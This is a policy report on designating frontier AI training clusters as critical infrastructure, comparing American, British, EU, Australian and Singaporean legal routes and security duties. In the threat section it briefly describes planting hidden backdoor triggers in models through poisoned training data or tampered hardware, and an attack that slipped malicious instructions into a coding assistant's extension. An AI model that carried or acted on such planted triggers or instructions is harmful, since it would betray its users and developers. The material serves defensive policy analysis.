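# Designating Frontier AI Training Clusters as Critical Infrastructure: Security Duties, State Powers and Consequences

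## Training clusters, model weights and the meaning of critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure is the legal term for the systems whose loss would harm a country most, such as power grids, water supplies and telephone networks. A government can designate a sector, a company or a site as critical infrastructure by law or executive act. Depending on the country, the owner may then have to meet security standards, report attacks, and accept inspectors, government orders or, at the extreme, officials who operate its systems. The owner may also get help from the state's security agencies.

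Frontier training clusters are candidates for critical infrastructure status. Each is a very large group of linked AI chips, with its power, cooling and network, that a company uses to train the most capable AI models. The biggest sites can draw as much electricity as a large city, and they produce model weights that foreign intelligence services have good reason to want.

### How a cluster makes a model

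A frontier AI model consists of numbers called model weights, stored in a file, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Training sets the weights by passing huge quantities of text and other data through the model, measuring how wrong its predictions are and adjusting the weights slightly, repeatedly for weeks or months. Thousands of chips do this together and have to exchange results as they go, so one broken part can stop all the others.

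Training runs routinely break down. When Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting the speed of training runs. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights and whatever else the software needs to resume, such as its place in the training data. After a failure, engineers isolate the faulty part, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since it was saved.

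A failure usually erases little work. If a developer saves a checkpoint every half hour, the average failure erases a quarter of an hour of training. On Meta's cluster, that was 4,096 chip-hours per failure and, as *Checkmate* (2025) estimates, as much as $15 million over the whole run. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a far smaller cluster of 504 chips, where checkpoints in one stage of training were 2.2 hours apart. The 23 aborted runs it reports lost just under an hour each on average, though some unexpected failures erased two to three hours.

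A training run can resume on different hardware. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that tries to save an extra checkpoint when the company wants its chips back for online services, and can later resume training on a cluster with a different number of chips. Checkpoints make interruptions less damaging, but they also increase the risk of theft because each one contains a full set of weights. A checkpoint from late in the run is probably worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

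Answering users' questions with a finished model, which engineers call serving or inference, is a different job from training. Serving has to run at all hours and works better close to customers, while training can happen wherever there is enough power, as the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, pointed out in its *Compute in America* series (2025). Training can also be postponed. Google's *How we're making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids* describes how the company cut the power used for machine learning during three episodes of strain on the grid in Omaha, but warns that Search, Maps and cloud customers in healthcare need high reliability. Google has since signed contracts on similar terms with at least five utilities, the latest of them announced in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*. Machine learning includes more than training,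 and a few hours' reduction is much less disruptive than a month's shutdown, but Google has volunteered to slow down work that outsiders will not miss.

The same chips can be used to train models and to serve them to users. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, in May 2026 and raised its customers' usage limits as part of the deal, so some of that capacity was for serving. A site may be a training cluster one month and not the next, which is a problem for a law that has to identify training clusters.

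### Who owns what, and an example

Colossus 1 also shows how many companies can be involved in one site. SpaceXAI owns the chips and Anthropic uses them, according to *Colossus 1* (2026), an entry in a database that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements. Elsewhere, a cloud company may rent the building from a landlord and rent its chips to an AI developer. Electricity comes from a utility or, increasingly in the United States, from a plant beside the data centre.

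The operator runs the data centre and controls physical access, cooling and cabling. The tenant is the AI developer that rents the computing power and holds the model weights. One company may fill both roles, but if they are split, a security duty that binds only the operator may not cover the company that decides who can access the weights.

The example cluster used below is hypothetical, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. It has 200,000 AI chips and 300 megawatts (MW) of IT power, meaning the electricity its computing hardware can draw. One company operates the cluster, and a separate AI developer rents all of it and stores 1 terabyte of model weights there. A terabyte can hold a trillion weights at one byte each and fits on a portable drive.

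The example cluster's numbers are realistic. Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips and 278 MW in February 2025, and by June 2026 it had grown to 340 MW, with an estimated capital cost of $12.9 billion. At the same price per megawatt, the example cluster would cost about $11 billion. Spread over the four years that IFP assumes for such hardware, this comes to almost $8 million a day, whether the chips are busy or idle.

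By the standards of late 2026 this is not a giant. The list in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, has three sites at more than twice its size:

| Site | IT power in November 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW |

San Diego, for comparison, uses about 800 MW on average. The order of the top two is uncertain, since about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimates are off by a factor of more than 1.4. A data centre is also not always a single cluster, because Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, even when no network links them. The largest sites are clearly growing, though. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch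 AI's count, and Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

### What an attacker could want

Security engineers sort attacks by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the system or its data, and availability means that the system works when people need it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, sets all three as goals. Besides the weights, it covers research and software that would help a rival build a similar model; the data going in, which an attacker could poison; and the answers coming out, which a rival could use to train an imitation.

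To steal a copy of the model in the example cluster, an attacker has to get one terabyte out of the building. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that the thief then has the model's abilities without having done the research, and can remove its safeguards and pass it on. Running a stolen model also costs much less than training one, and the owner cannot recall the copy. Research secrets can be even smaller than model weights; a better training method might fit in an email, or in the memory of an employee who changes jobs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, but a victim may never find out about a theft because the original file stays in place and keeps working.

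An attacker may have the subtler aim of corrupting the model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes model sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which plants hidden behaviour in it. (Sabotage in the wider, ordinary sense is any deliberate damage, physical or digital, to a cluster or to the model in training.) A developer's usual tests should catch a model that has become clearly less capable, but they are much less likely to catch a coding model that writes insecure software only when it is given a certain phrase.

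Planting such a trigger may take little poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough for models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Frontier models are larger, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main danger. Much training data comes from the public internet, so physical security at a designated site would not keep malicious documents out. Other attacks go through the site's hardware. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that an attacker who compromises a single hardware component could change a model's weights. Restoring a checkpoint helps only if someone notices the tampering and knows which checkpoint came before it.

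The third aim is to halt the work. Knocking out cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). If the example cluster lost power suddenly and its tenant saved checkpoints every half hour, the tenant would lose about fifteen minutes of training on average. Idle time would then cost almost $8 million a day. An attack that destroyed the chips or the stored checkpoints would be far worse, since replacing them on that scale takes a long time.

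Banerjee and Aarne judge that market incentives already protect availability, because companies lose revenue and customers during outages. They think confidentiality has received some attention and integrity too little. They are right about availability when it comes to ordinary breakdowns, but companies have much less commercial reason to prepare for sabotage by a foreign state. Their ranking is still a problem for designation, because infrastructure law focuses mainly on availability, which companies already have the strongest reasons to protect.

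### A label that other laws use

The American definition of critical infrastructure comes from the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. Now codified at 42 U.S.C. § 5195c, it covers physical and virtual systems so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on its security, its economic security, or the health or safety of its people.

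That definition creates a label but imposes no duties itself. Other laws attach duties and powers to the label, either by citing the definition or by using a variant of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives several examples. Federal sentencing guidelines provide for heavier penalties when a hacker disrupts critical infrastructure. In a declared grid emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order the operators of critical electric infrastructure to take specific measures. In the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), Congress directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, to require some companies to report cyberattacks.

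The obligations attached to the label also vary widely, and a designation meant only as advice can become binding. In March 2020 CISA published an advisory list of critical infrastructure workers. Some states then wrote the list into their rules on which workplaces could stay open during the pandemic, which made it binding there. For most companies in the 16 US critical infrastructure sectors, however, the status has mainly meant voluntary cooperation, in which the government offers information and free security services and the owner decides what to spend.

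The 2001 act aims to keep services running. Its stated policy is that disruptions should be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable" and as harmless as possible. That goal makes sense for a gas network. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire broke out at a small pumping station in rural Michigan. The governor had to ask residents to turn down their heating so that the system would not collapse, and carmakers temporarily shut down production.

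If the example cluster caught fire on a day like that, in the middle of a training run, the operator and the tenant would know within minutes. The public might notice nothing for weeks, and then only that a new model was late. If the site was also serving users, they would notice at once, at least until the tenant moved them to other data centres. If someone copied the weights instead, every chip would keep running and no customer would complain. The 2001 policy would not count this as a disruption, even though the loss, unlike fire damage, could not be repaired.

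The wording has the same gap, because stealing something neither incapacitates nor destroys it. CISA used slightly broader wording in 2019, when it drew up a list of national critical functions as a framework for analysing risk and defined them by the harm that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would do. "Corruption" covers tampering with a model but not copying it.

None of this rules out designation. The definition determines which assets qualify, and a legislature can then attach whatever duties it likes, including preventing theft. But under the present wording, a training cluster qualifies only if losing it would be debilitating, which is arguable in 2026. The case that it would be rests more on strategy than on public services. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from automated research inside the developer, which would give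 rival states a motive to stop the work as well as to steal it. Brookings similarly points to how much value sits in a single facility and how quickly its loss could become a national disadvantage. If they are right, a month's halt could be a serious loss to the country even if no public services were disrupted. A government that doubts this, and worries mainly about theft, would do better to write theft into the definition.

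## Choosing what to designate and by which legal route

A government that wants to protect the example cluster has to decide what to designate. The widest choice is the whole AI sector, which includes the cluster, the developer that rents it, the companies that design its chips and those that sell AI services. Designating data centres as a class would cover the cluster's operator along with firms that host hospital records and online shops. A list of named companies could include the AI developer even if it owns no buildings. The narrowest choice is to designate individual sites.

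A broad designation is easy to announce, but its duties tend to be light because they have to suit very different businesses. A narrow designation can impose heavier duties, provided that somebody keeps the list of designated clusters current as companies rent, swap and repurpose them. The available penalties also depend on the legal instrument. An American president can add a critical infrastructure sector by signing a memorandum, but new fines for companies that ignore it would require an act of Congress.

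### The American sector system

National Security Memorandum 22, which President Biden signed on 30 April 2024, sorts American critical infrastructure into the same 16 sectors as the 2013 directive it replaced: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industrial base, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government services and facilities, healthcare, information technology (IT), nuclear power, transport, and water. Each sector has at least one Sector Risk Management Agency, a federal agency responsible for its security, such as the Treasury for financial services and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. CISA manages eight sectors, including IT and communications (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

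The sectors have no register of members. A company belongs to a sector because of what it does, so the operator of the example cluster may already be in the IT sector without having been told. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, criticises the current arrangement, in which AI data centres fall under several sectors with different lead agencies. On that reading, the cluster's problem is less a lack of critical infrastructure status than the lack of an agency that considers the cluster its responsibility.

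Memorandum 22 has remained in effect since the administration that wrote it left office. President Trump ordered a review of critical infrastructure policy, including Memorandum 22, in March 2025, but the American Security Project still treated the memorandum as the governing framework in June 2026, and Johnson still counted 16 sectors that August. In July 2026, the Trump administration created ANCHOR-CI, a system of councils where officials and companies can talk. ANCHOR-CI did not add a sector, and it provides no liability protection for what participants share.

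### CISA's four tests, applied to training clusters

In the defence authorisation act for 2021, Congress asked for a review of the critical infrastructure sectors and a process for adding new ones. CISA responded with four tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that wants an AI sector, sets them out in *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026) and concludes that AI as a whole passes. Training clusters alone are a harder case. The tests guide the decision, but a president could add a sector that fails them.

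A sector must be a collection of assets that provide common functions to the economy, government or society. Power stations all make electricity, which customers can use regardless of which station produced it. A training cluster makes a private product for one company, and the public can use the finished model only after the developer moves it to serving hardware. Training clusters arguably share the function of producing models on which other software depends, but developers, chips and serving sites also contribute to that function, so it would define an AI sector rather than a sector of training clusters. The membership of a training-cluster sector would also be unstable, since sites switch between training and serving.

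Disruption of the sector must also have a debilitating impact, as in the 2001 definition. ARI gives many examples of dependence on AI. The Food and Drug Administration uses it to review drug applications, the border agency to analyse crossing patterns, and the armed forces to pick targets. But these uses all run on finished models, so they would continue if a cluster used only for training were lost.

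ARI's better argument for this test is that the industry is concentrated. A handful of companies build the models beneath a great deal of other software, so a flaw that enters during training could spread to everything built on top. As an illustration, ARI describes a July 2025 attack on Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The attacker slipped malicious instructions into an official release of an extension with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped them from running. Because the attacker tampered with the extension and not with a model in training, the case is evidence of how far a bad update can travel but provides little evidence about clusters. Clusters may pass this test, but more because of the harm a corrupted model could do than because of the harm from an outage.

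The third condition is that existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage the risks. Training clusters have a strong case here, at least for theft. According to the American Security Project, no federal rule requires background checks or clearances for people with access to AI data centres. FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, includes physical requirements against insiders, but it applies only to systems the government uses. If the tenant of the example cluster has no federal customers, it can largely decide for itself how to protect its weights. A sceptic could reply that the cluster already belongs to the IT sector, whose lead agency, CISA, has not made it a priority. Creating a new sector would be one remedy, but instructing CISA to act would be simpler.

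Finally, the sector must benefit meaningfully from the coordination that comes with the status. Johnson lists what the government offers, often free of charge: help with incident response and continuity, cybersecurity software, access to federal monitoring systems and real-time threat intelligence. A developer that can rent an $11 billion cluster can buy its own software, so its main gain would probably be something it cannot buy, classified knowledge of which foreign service is trying to get in. Even this does not strictly depend on designation. ARI itself recounts that in April 2026, when AI had no sector either, the White House science office directed federal agencies to share information with AI companies about foreign campaigns to copy American models by querying them on an industrial scale.

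Governments therefore have reason to pay attention to training clusters, but little reason to treat them as a sector of their own. The clusters fit better as the priority assets within a larger category.

### Why space and the bioeconomy stayed out

Space systems and the bioeconomy (roughly, industries that make things with biology) were candidates before AI, and CISA proposed evaluating both under its framework. In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a body set up by Congress, recommended making space a critical infrastructure sector. It argued that adversaries had already attacked space systems, that other sectors depended on them, that they had unusual technical features, and that much of their ground equipment was abroad.

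Memorandum 22 did not add space or the bioeconomy as a sector. Senior officials explained that space was already so ingrained in many sectors that a separate one did not "make sense", and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not unique enough. ARI adds that both fields already had regulators, with the Pentagon and the Federal Communications Commission, for example, sharing responsibility for much of space. ARI argues that AI meets the conditions the other two failed, because it has no comparable regulator and faces threats not found elsewhere, such as poisoned training data and stolen model weights.

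The argument is persuasive against the objection to the bioeconomy but much less so against the objection to space. ARI's main evidence that AI is critical is that it is now embedded in government, finance, energy and software. Officials gave nearly the same reason for refusing to make space a sector. A narrower designation avoids this objection, because a few dozen enormous buildings are not ingrained in everything, but it runs into the test of common functions. Anyone drafting an AI designation therefore has to accept one of these two problems.

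### The American proposals

ARI proposes a broad sector with four parts: the development of models, including their weights; the data centres and hardware that run them; the design and manufacture of AI chips; and the systems that deliver AI to customers. It also includes power plants and communications links that companies build specifically for AI computing. ARI wants the president to create the sector by memorandum, with a lead agency. Creating the sector would bring its members under the incident reporting law, CIRCIA. To narrow this scope afterwards, the lead agency would pick out systemically important entities, a category that Memorandum 22 already uses, while CISA and the standards agency NIST would classify AI systems by how advanced they are, what they are for and how much harm they could do.

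This is the most complete of the American options for the example cluster. It covers the operator and the tenant, and the sector expressly includes the weights. But the same label would also cover chip factories and companies that resell chatbots. The example cluster would get special treatment only if officials took the second step, and they could easily spend a year or two on the first.

The American Security Project proposes making AI data centres the 17th critical infrastructure sector, under CISA, and leaving out the rest of the AI industry. The president would do this by amending or replacing National Security Memorandum 22. The group's main concern, which it calls continuity of compute, is that government agencies and infrastructure operators increasingly hand decisions to AI systems that would stop working if the data centres did. This concern applies to data centres that run deployed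 models, so a cluster used only for training would be covered because of its size instead.

To keep the sector small, the American Security Project recommends borrowing the size threshold in Executive Order 14318, a July 2025 order on faster permits for data centres. The order covers facilities that need more than 100 MW of new electrical load for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data generation. The example cluster, at 300 MW, would qualify if it was a new build. This definition is better than a megawatt figure alone because it excludes ordinary hosting. But "new load" is a permitting test and an odd basis for a security duty, since it could leave out an old data centre whose owner had filled it with AI chips without asking the utility for more power.

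The report also mentions H.R. 5927 as an alternative for Congress. The bill would extend the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put certain orders ahead of others, to designated AI projects, with its own threshold. Based on that description, it would help a cluster get built and powered, but it would be a weak substitute for a law on protecting one.

A third option is to add frontier AI to an existing sector. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that he expects the government to cover at least frontier models one day, either in a new sector or in existing ones such as IT and telecommunications. The Secretary of Homeland Security set a precedent in January 2017 by making election systems a subsector of government facilities. The secretary did so by issuing a statement, without waiting for Congress, and over the objections of state officials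 who feared a federal takeover. A frontier AI subsector within IT could be created as quickly, and CISA already leads that sector. But AI developers would be a small minority among many software and hardware companies, with plans and priorities that long predate them.

The government could also work from a list of companies, as it has recently begun to do. CISA has chosen about 100 owners of critical infrastructure for talks on hardening their systems, according to *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, November 2026). A government working group first listed the companies whose functions matter most to the economy, public health and safety, national security and defence. CISA then compared this list with five to six years of intelligence on what foreign hackers seemed to value, such as networks where they had planted access for later use. It first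 called the companies that appeared in both.

Starks names no companies, so it is not public whether any AI developer is among them. The method would somewhat disadvantage AI developers, because it uses five or six years of intelligence, reaching back to 2020, when few spies knew of them. One advantage for a case like the example cluster is that if CISA put the AI developer on the list, it would presumably also speak to the data centre operator. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that if a port was especially important, the agency would speak to its energy and telecommunications providers as well as to the port. But a company can take part in these conversations without changing anything.

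In a 2013 executive order on cybersecurity, President Obama told officials to identify infrastructure where a cyberattack could be catastrophic, but barred them from listing commercial IT products or consumer IT services. A lawyer for an AI developer could have used that exclusion to argue that the developer should not be listed. Any new list meant to cover AI companies should explicitly include them.

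The closest American route for designating a single site is through electricity law. A May 2025 executive order on nuclear power directed the Secretary of Energy to begin designating AI data centres as critical defence facilities if they are at Department of Energy sites or operated in coordination with them. Because this status is tied to government sites and defence, the example cluster, a commercial site with a commercial tenant, would not qualify as it stands.

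### The doubts, and where Washington stands

Hayden is sympathetic to designation but has two practical reservations. First, other industries, including space and cloud computing, have asked for the same status. Because the label influences how agencies divide limited staff and money, each addition leaves a little less for the others. Second, he predicts that agencies would fight over which of them leads. ARI and the American Security Project both favour CISA, partly because it already works across many sectors, but Johnson notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments have played a more prominent part under Trump. That fight could delay a designation for longer than any dispute over thresholds.

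Congress has considered the subject but not settled it. In April 2026 Andy Ogles, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity, announced a hearing on cyber threats to telecommunications networks, data centres and satellites. This grouping suggests that the subcommittee saw data centres as one part of communications infrastructure, which is closer to Hayden's absorption than to a sector of their own. Advocates for satellites had already asked for a separate sector and failed to get one.

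By early December 2026 the White House had not announced a critical infrastructure sector for AI or data centres. CISA's strategic plan, published in October, gives little sign that one is coming and mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). In August the administration dropped data centres from its list of critical and emerging technologies, according to ServerNews' *ЦОД — это обыденность* (2026), which relayed a report from Tom's Hardware. That list is separate from the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, so the removal did not change data centres' critical infrastructure status.

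### Britain: data centres as a class

The British government went further in September 2024 by designating data centres as critical national infrastructure, as Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026) recount in *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament. The designation put data centres on an equal footing with water and energy but set no minimum requirements for security or resilience, a gap the government acknowledges in its policy paper, also titled *Data centres* and updated in March 2026.

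The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is meant to fill that gap. It would make data centres an essential service under regulations from 2018, with the communications regulator Ofcom in charge. It would cover data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW for enterprise data centres, which a company runs solely for its own IT needs. The government can adjust the scope later.

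Its choice of example explains the low threshold. During a heatwave in July 2022, two data centres serving one hospital trust failed, and most clinical IT systems went down at three hospitals. Failures at small sites can cause this kind of damage, so a law meant to prevent it has to cover them. The example cluster is 300 times the threshold and would equal about 15 per cent of the roughly 2,000 MW that Clark and colleagues give for national data centre capacity. The thresholds do not distinguish it from a 1 MW building full of email servers, although the operator's duty to provide "appropriate and proportionate" security could require more at the larger site.

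Ofcom's regime exempts services that handle secret or top secret data for the government. If the tenant took on classified defence work, the site doing that work might fall outside the regime just as it became more attractive to spies. Other government security rules would presumably apply, but the civilian regulator could lose its ability to monitor the site.

The bill was not yet law in the first week of December 2026. It reached the House of Lords on 17 June, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to take up the Commons' response on 7 December. Even after royal assent, the data centre provisions will need secondary legislation to take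 effect.

On 19 October the government tabled a late amendment intended to help it learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Later regulations will set out the details after consultation with industry. The regulations could cover the companies that hold the models, which the data centre provisions do not.

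### The European Union, Australia and Singapore

The EU's NIS2 directive, its main cybersecurity law for essential services, sets its threshold by company size, while Britain sets its threshold in megawatts. NIS2 generally covers data centre providers with at least 50 staff, or with more than €10 million in both turnover and assets. It treats a data centre as a service to others, and its recitals exclude in-house data centres that a company owns and runs for itself. The operator of the example cluster would be covered because it rents to a separate developer. If the developer bought the site and trained its own models there, the same building could stop being covered as a data centre. A developer that sold access to its models from the site might still be covered as a cloud provider, depending on the regulator. Britain's rule avoids this problem by covering enterprise sites from 10 MW.

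The Critical Entities Resilience directive, a companion law to NIS2, covers physical as well as digital threats. Member states had until July 2026 to identify their critical entities, which can include data centre providers. But the directive exempts digital infrastructure from its own resilience duties and leaves these to NIS2, so the main effect of being identified is closer supervision under NIS2.

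EU directives also depend on national laws to implement them. Member states had until October 2024 to transpose NIS2, but Ireland, home to many of Europe's largest data centres, published its bill only in 2026 (Irish Legal News, *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published*, 2026).

Australia classifies data centres mainly by whose data they handle. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, as amended, a data storage or processing asset is critical if its provider knowingly uses it wholly or mainly to serve government customers commercially, or to handle business-critical data for other critical infrastructure. This is a sensible way to identify the data centres that hospitals and banks depend on, but it would miss the example cluster, whose only customer is an AI developer training its own model. However, the home affairs minister can privately declare an individual asset critical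 if it matters enough to the nation's stability, defence or security. Of the regimes compared here, Australia's has the clearest power to designate a single commercial site, and the declaration can stay secret, so it need not show attackers which site the government values most.

Singapore chose licensing. In October 2026, Parliament passed a law that will require about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres to hold a licence, with fines of up to $1 million or 10 per cent of local turnover (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). A licence gives the regulator a named company to deal with from the start, but this law too covers data centres, not what their customers keep in them.

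The table shows where each route would leave the example cluster, with its separate operator and tenant.

| Route | What it takes | Operator | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sector (ARI) | Presidential memorandum | Covered | Covered |
| AI data centres as 17th sector (American Security Project) | Presidential memorandum | Covered at 300 MW | Not clearly |
| Existing IT sector | Nothing, or an agency decision | Probably in already | Probably in already |
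| CISA's list of companies | Agency choice | Possibly, as a supplier | Only if chosen |
| UK bill | Act and regulations | Covered | Not as a tenant |
| EU NIS2 | National law | Covered | Not as a tenant |
| Australian act | Ministerial declaration | Covered if declared | Not automatically |

### Two drafting errors

Power consumption is an attractive threshold because it is easy to measure and hard to hide, but it does not show what a building is used for. A 1 MW threshold would cover thousands of servers that run payrolls and websites. Raising it to 100 MW would exclude most of these but still cover large cloud sites alongside training clusters. A power threshold can also miss copies of the model weights. Storing the example cluster's 1 terabyte of weights takes almost no power, so if the tenant kept a backup copy in a small server room across town, no megawatt threshold would cover it.

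A measure of computing power works better. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, called for companies to report any cluster in one data centre with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. If each chip in the example cluster manages about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a typical figure for an AI chip of 2023, then 200,000 of them reach 2 × 10²⁰, twice the threshold. A hospital's hosting company falls far below it. However, faster chips bring ever smaller sites over the threshold, so someone has to keep raising it. The measure also does not distinguish training from serving, so the law must require companies to state what they use a cluster for and to update their answer when the use changes.

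The other error is to put the security duty on the operator when the tenant holds the weights. If the British bill applied to the example cluster, the operator would have to secure the systems on which its own service relies, and that service consists of space, power, cooling and physical protection. A thief could log in with a password stolen from one of the tenant's researchers and copy the latest checkpoint even if the operator had complied with every duty it had. The tenant decides which researchers can read the checkpoint, but the data centre provisions place no duty on the tenant.

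Designating only the tenant would create the opposite gap. The developer can encrypt its weights and vet its own staff, but it does not control who services the cooling system or repairs the servers. To cover both companies, a government can make the operator of any site above a computing threshold responsible for buildings, power and hardware, and make whichever company controls access to the weights responsible for protecting them, wherever it keeps the copies. If the law covers only one of the two, that company can pass some of the requirements to the other by contract, as banks already do with their cloud providers. But an operator with a waiting list of customers has little reason to accept terms that its own regulator does not require.

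## Setting security duties and giving government help

Designating the example cluster would affect what help its operator and tenant can ask of the government and what duties the government can impose on them. The help and the duties usually come from different laws, and a country can have one without the other. The United States relies mostly on help, while the EU, Britain and Australia rely more on duties backed by fines.

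### What the government can offer

Classified warnings, which a developer cannot buy, can be very specific. An intelligence agency might learn that a foreign service has recruited someone at a cooling contractor or built a copy of the tenant's login page. To receive such a warning, somebody at the company needs a security clearance. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sponsors clearances for people at critical infrastructure companies who cannot get one through a government contract. But people with clearances cannot pass the details on, so the tenant's security chief may know exactly why a supplier must be dropped but be unable to tell the engineers who have to replace its equipment.

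CISA's free services are more ordinary. It scans internet-facing systems for known flaws, runs exercises, sends advisers to inspect a site's physical security and can help after a breach. These services are a big improvement for a small water utility, which may have no security staff. The tenant of the example cluster would benefit mainly from help after an attack by a foreign state, when CISA can compare the intruder's tools with those it has seen at other victims.

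Companies also worry about what happens to the information they hand over. Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, a company can voluntarily tell DHS about its weaknesses and ask for that information to be protected. If a cluster's operator submits a protected plan showing that one substation feeds every cooling pump, nobody can obtain the plan from DHS through a freedom of information request or use the submission directly in a civil lawsuit. The Act covers critical infrastructure in general, so the operator can probably use it today, before the government designates a new AI sector.

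CISA may not have the staff to do much more, having lost about a third of its workforce in 2025. Geller reported in September that the agency was preparing to bring in about 250 people to rebuild core teams (*CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, 2026). A month later, Geller found no role for CISA in the government's latest AI security project (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). ARI and the American Security Project both want CISA to lead on AI, but if a designation gave it that job without more staff, CISA might not be able to provide the promised help.

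### The councils that closed and reopened

From 2006 to 2025, companies and agencies met through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Each sector had a council of companies and trade associations, which chose its own members, and a matching council of government agencies. The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires groups that give the federal government collective advice to open their meetings to the public. The Department of Homeland Security exempted CIPAC from that law, as its *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023) records. A power company could therefore describe an unrepaired weakness without revealing it to attackers.

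Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025. The administration offered little explanation beyond saying the system was not flexible enough, according to Smart Cities Dive. The sector councils lost the legal basis for their private meetings, though companies could still talk to the government through other channels, such as the National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center.

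The replacement, ANCHOR-CI, arrived on 1 July 2026, almost sixteen months later. It keeps the sector councils and adds three other kinds: cross-sector councils for shared threats, industry councils for businesses that span several sectors, and regional councils. DHS set it up for two years and can renew it any number of times, for two years each time.

The industry councils could suit training clusters well. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* points out that cloud companies and data centre operators have long fit poorly into the sector system. CISA could create an AI industry council that includes both the operator and the tenant of the example cluster, without a presidential memorandum or a debate over whether AI is a sector. Anyone who wants designation mainly to get government and industry talking should probably try this first.

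But the councils are less independent, because CISA now approves them, their members and their leaders, and its director can add or remove members. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argues that CISA could use this control to convene the right companies quickly instead of waiting for an industry to agree. CISA could also exclude an AI developer that has fallen out with the administration.

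Accounts differ on how much legal protection survived. FDD writes that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections, while WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing body, regrets in *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) that the liability protections are missing. They probably mean different protections. A former CISA official explains in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that the exemption from open-meeting rules carried over. But that exemption does not stop someone from requesting the records under freedom of information law, or protect a company from being sued or fined over what it admits in meetings. For those protections, companies have to rely on other laws, one of which is about to expire.

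### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA despite the shared initials, protects companies that share signs of a cyberattack with the government or with each other. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025), a law firm's note, lists protections against liability and antitrust claims, as well as limits on disclosure under freedom of information law and on how regulators can use the information.

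Suppose the tenant of the example cluster finds malicious software on a server that can read checkpoints. The tenant can send the software's digital fingerprint and the attacker's internet addresses to CISA and to rival AI developers, who can then search their own networks. The act protects this sharing whether or not AI is a critical infrastructure sector, because it applies to companies generally.

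The law is in force in the first week of December 2026 but is due to expire on 11 December, under the stopgap funding bill described by DiMolfetta (2026) in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. It first lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November until the end of January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*. Congress has since renewed it for a series of short periods, with gaps.

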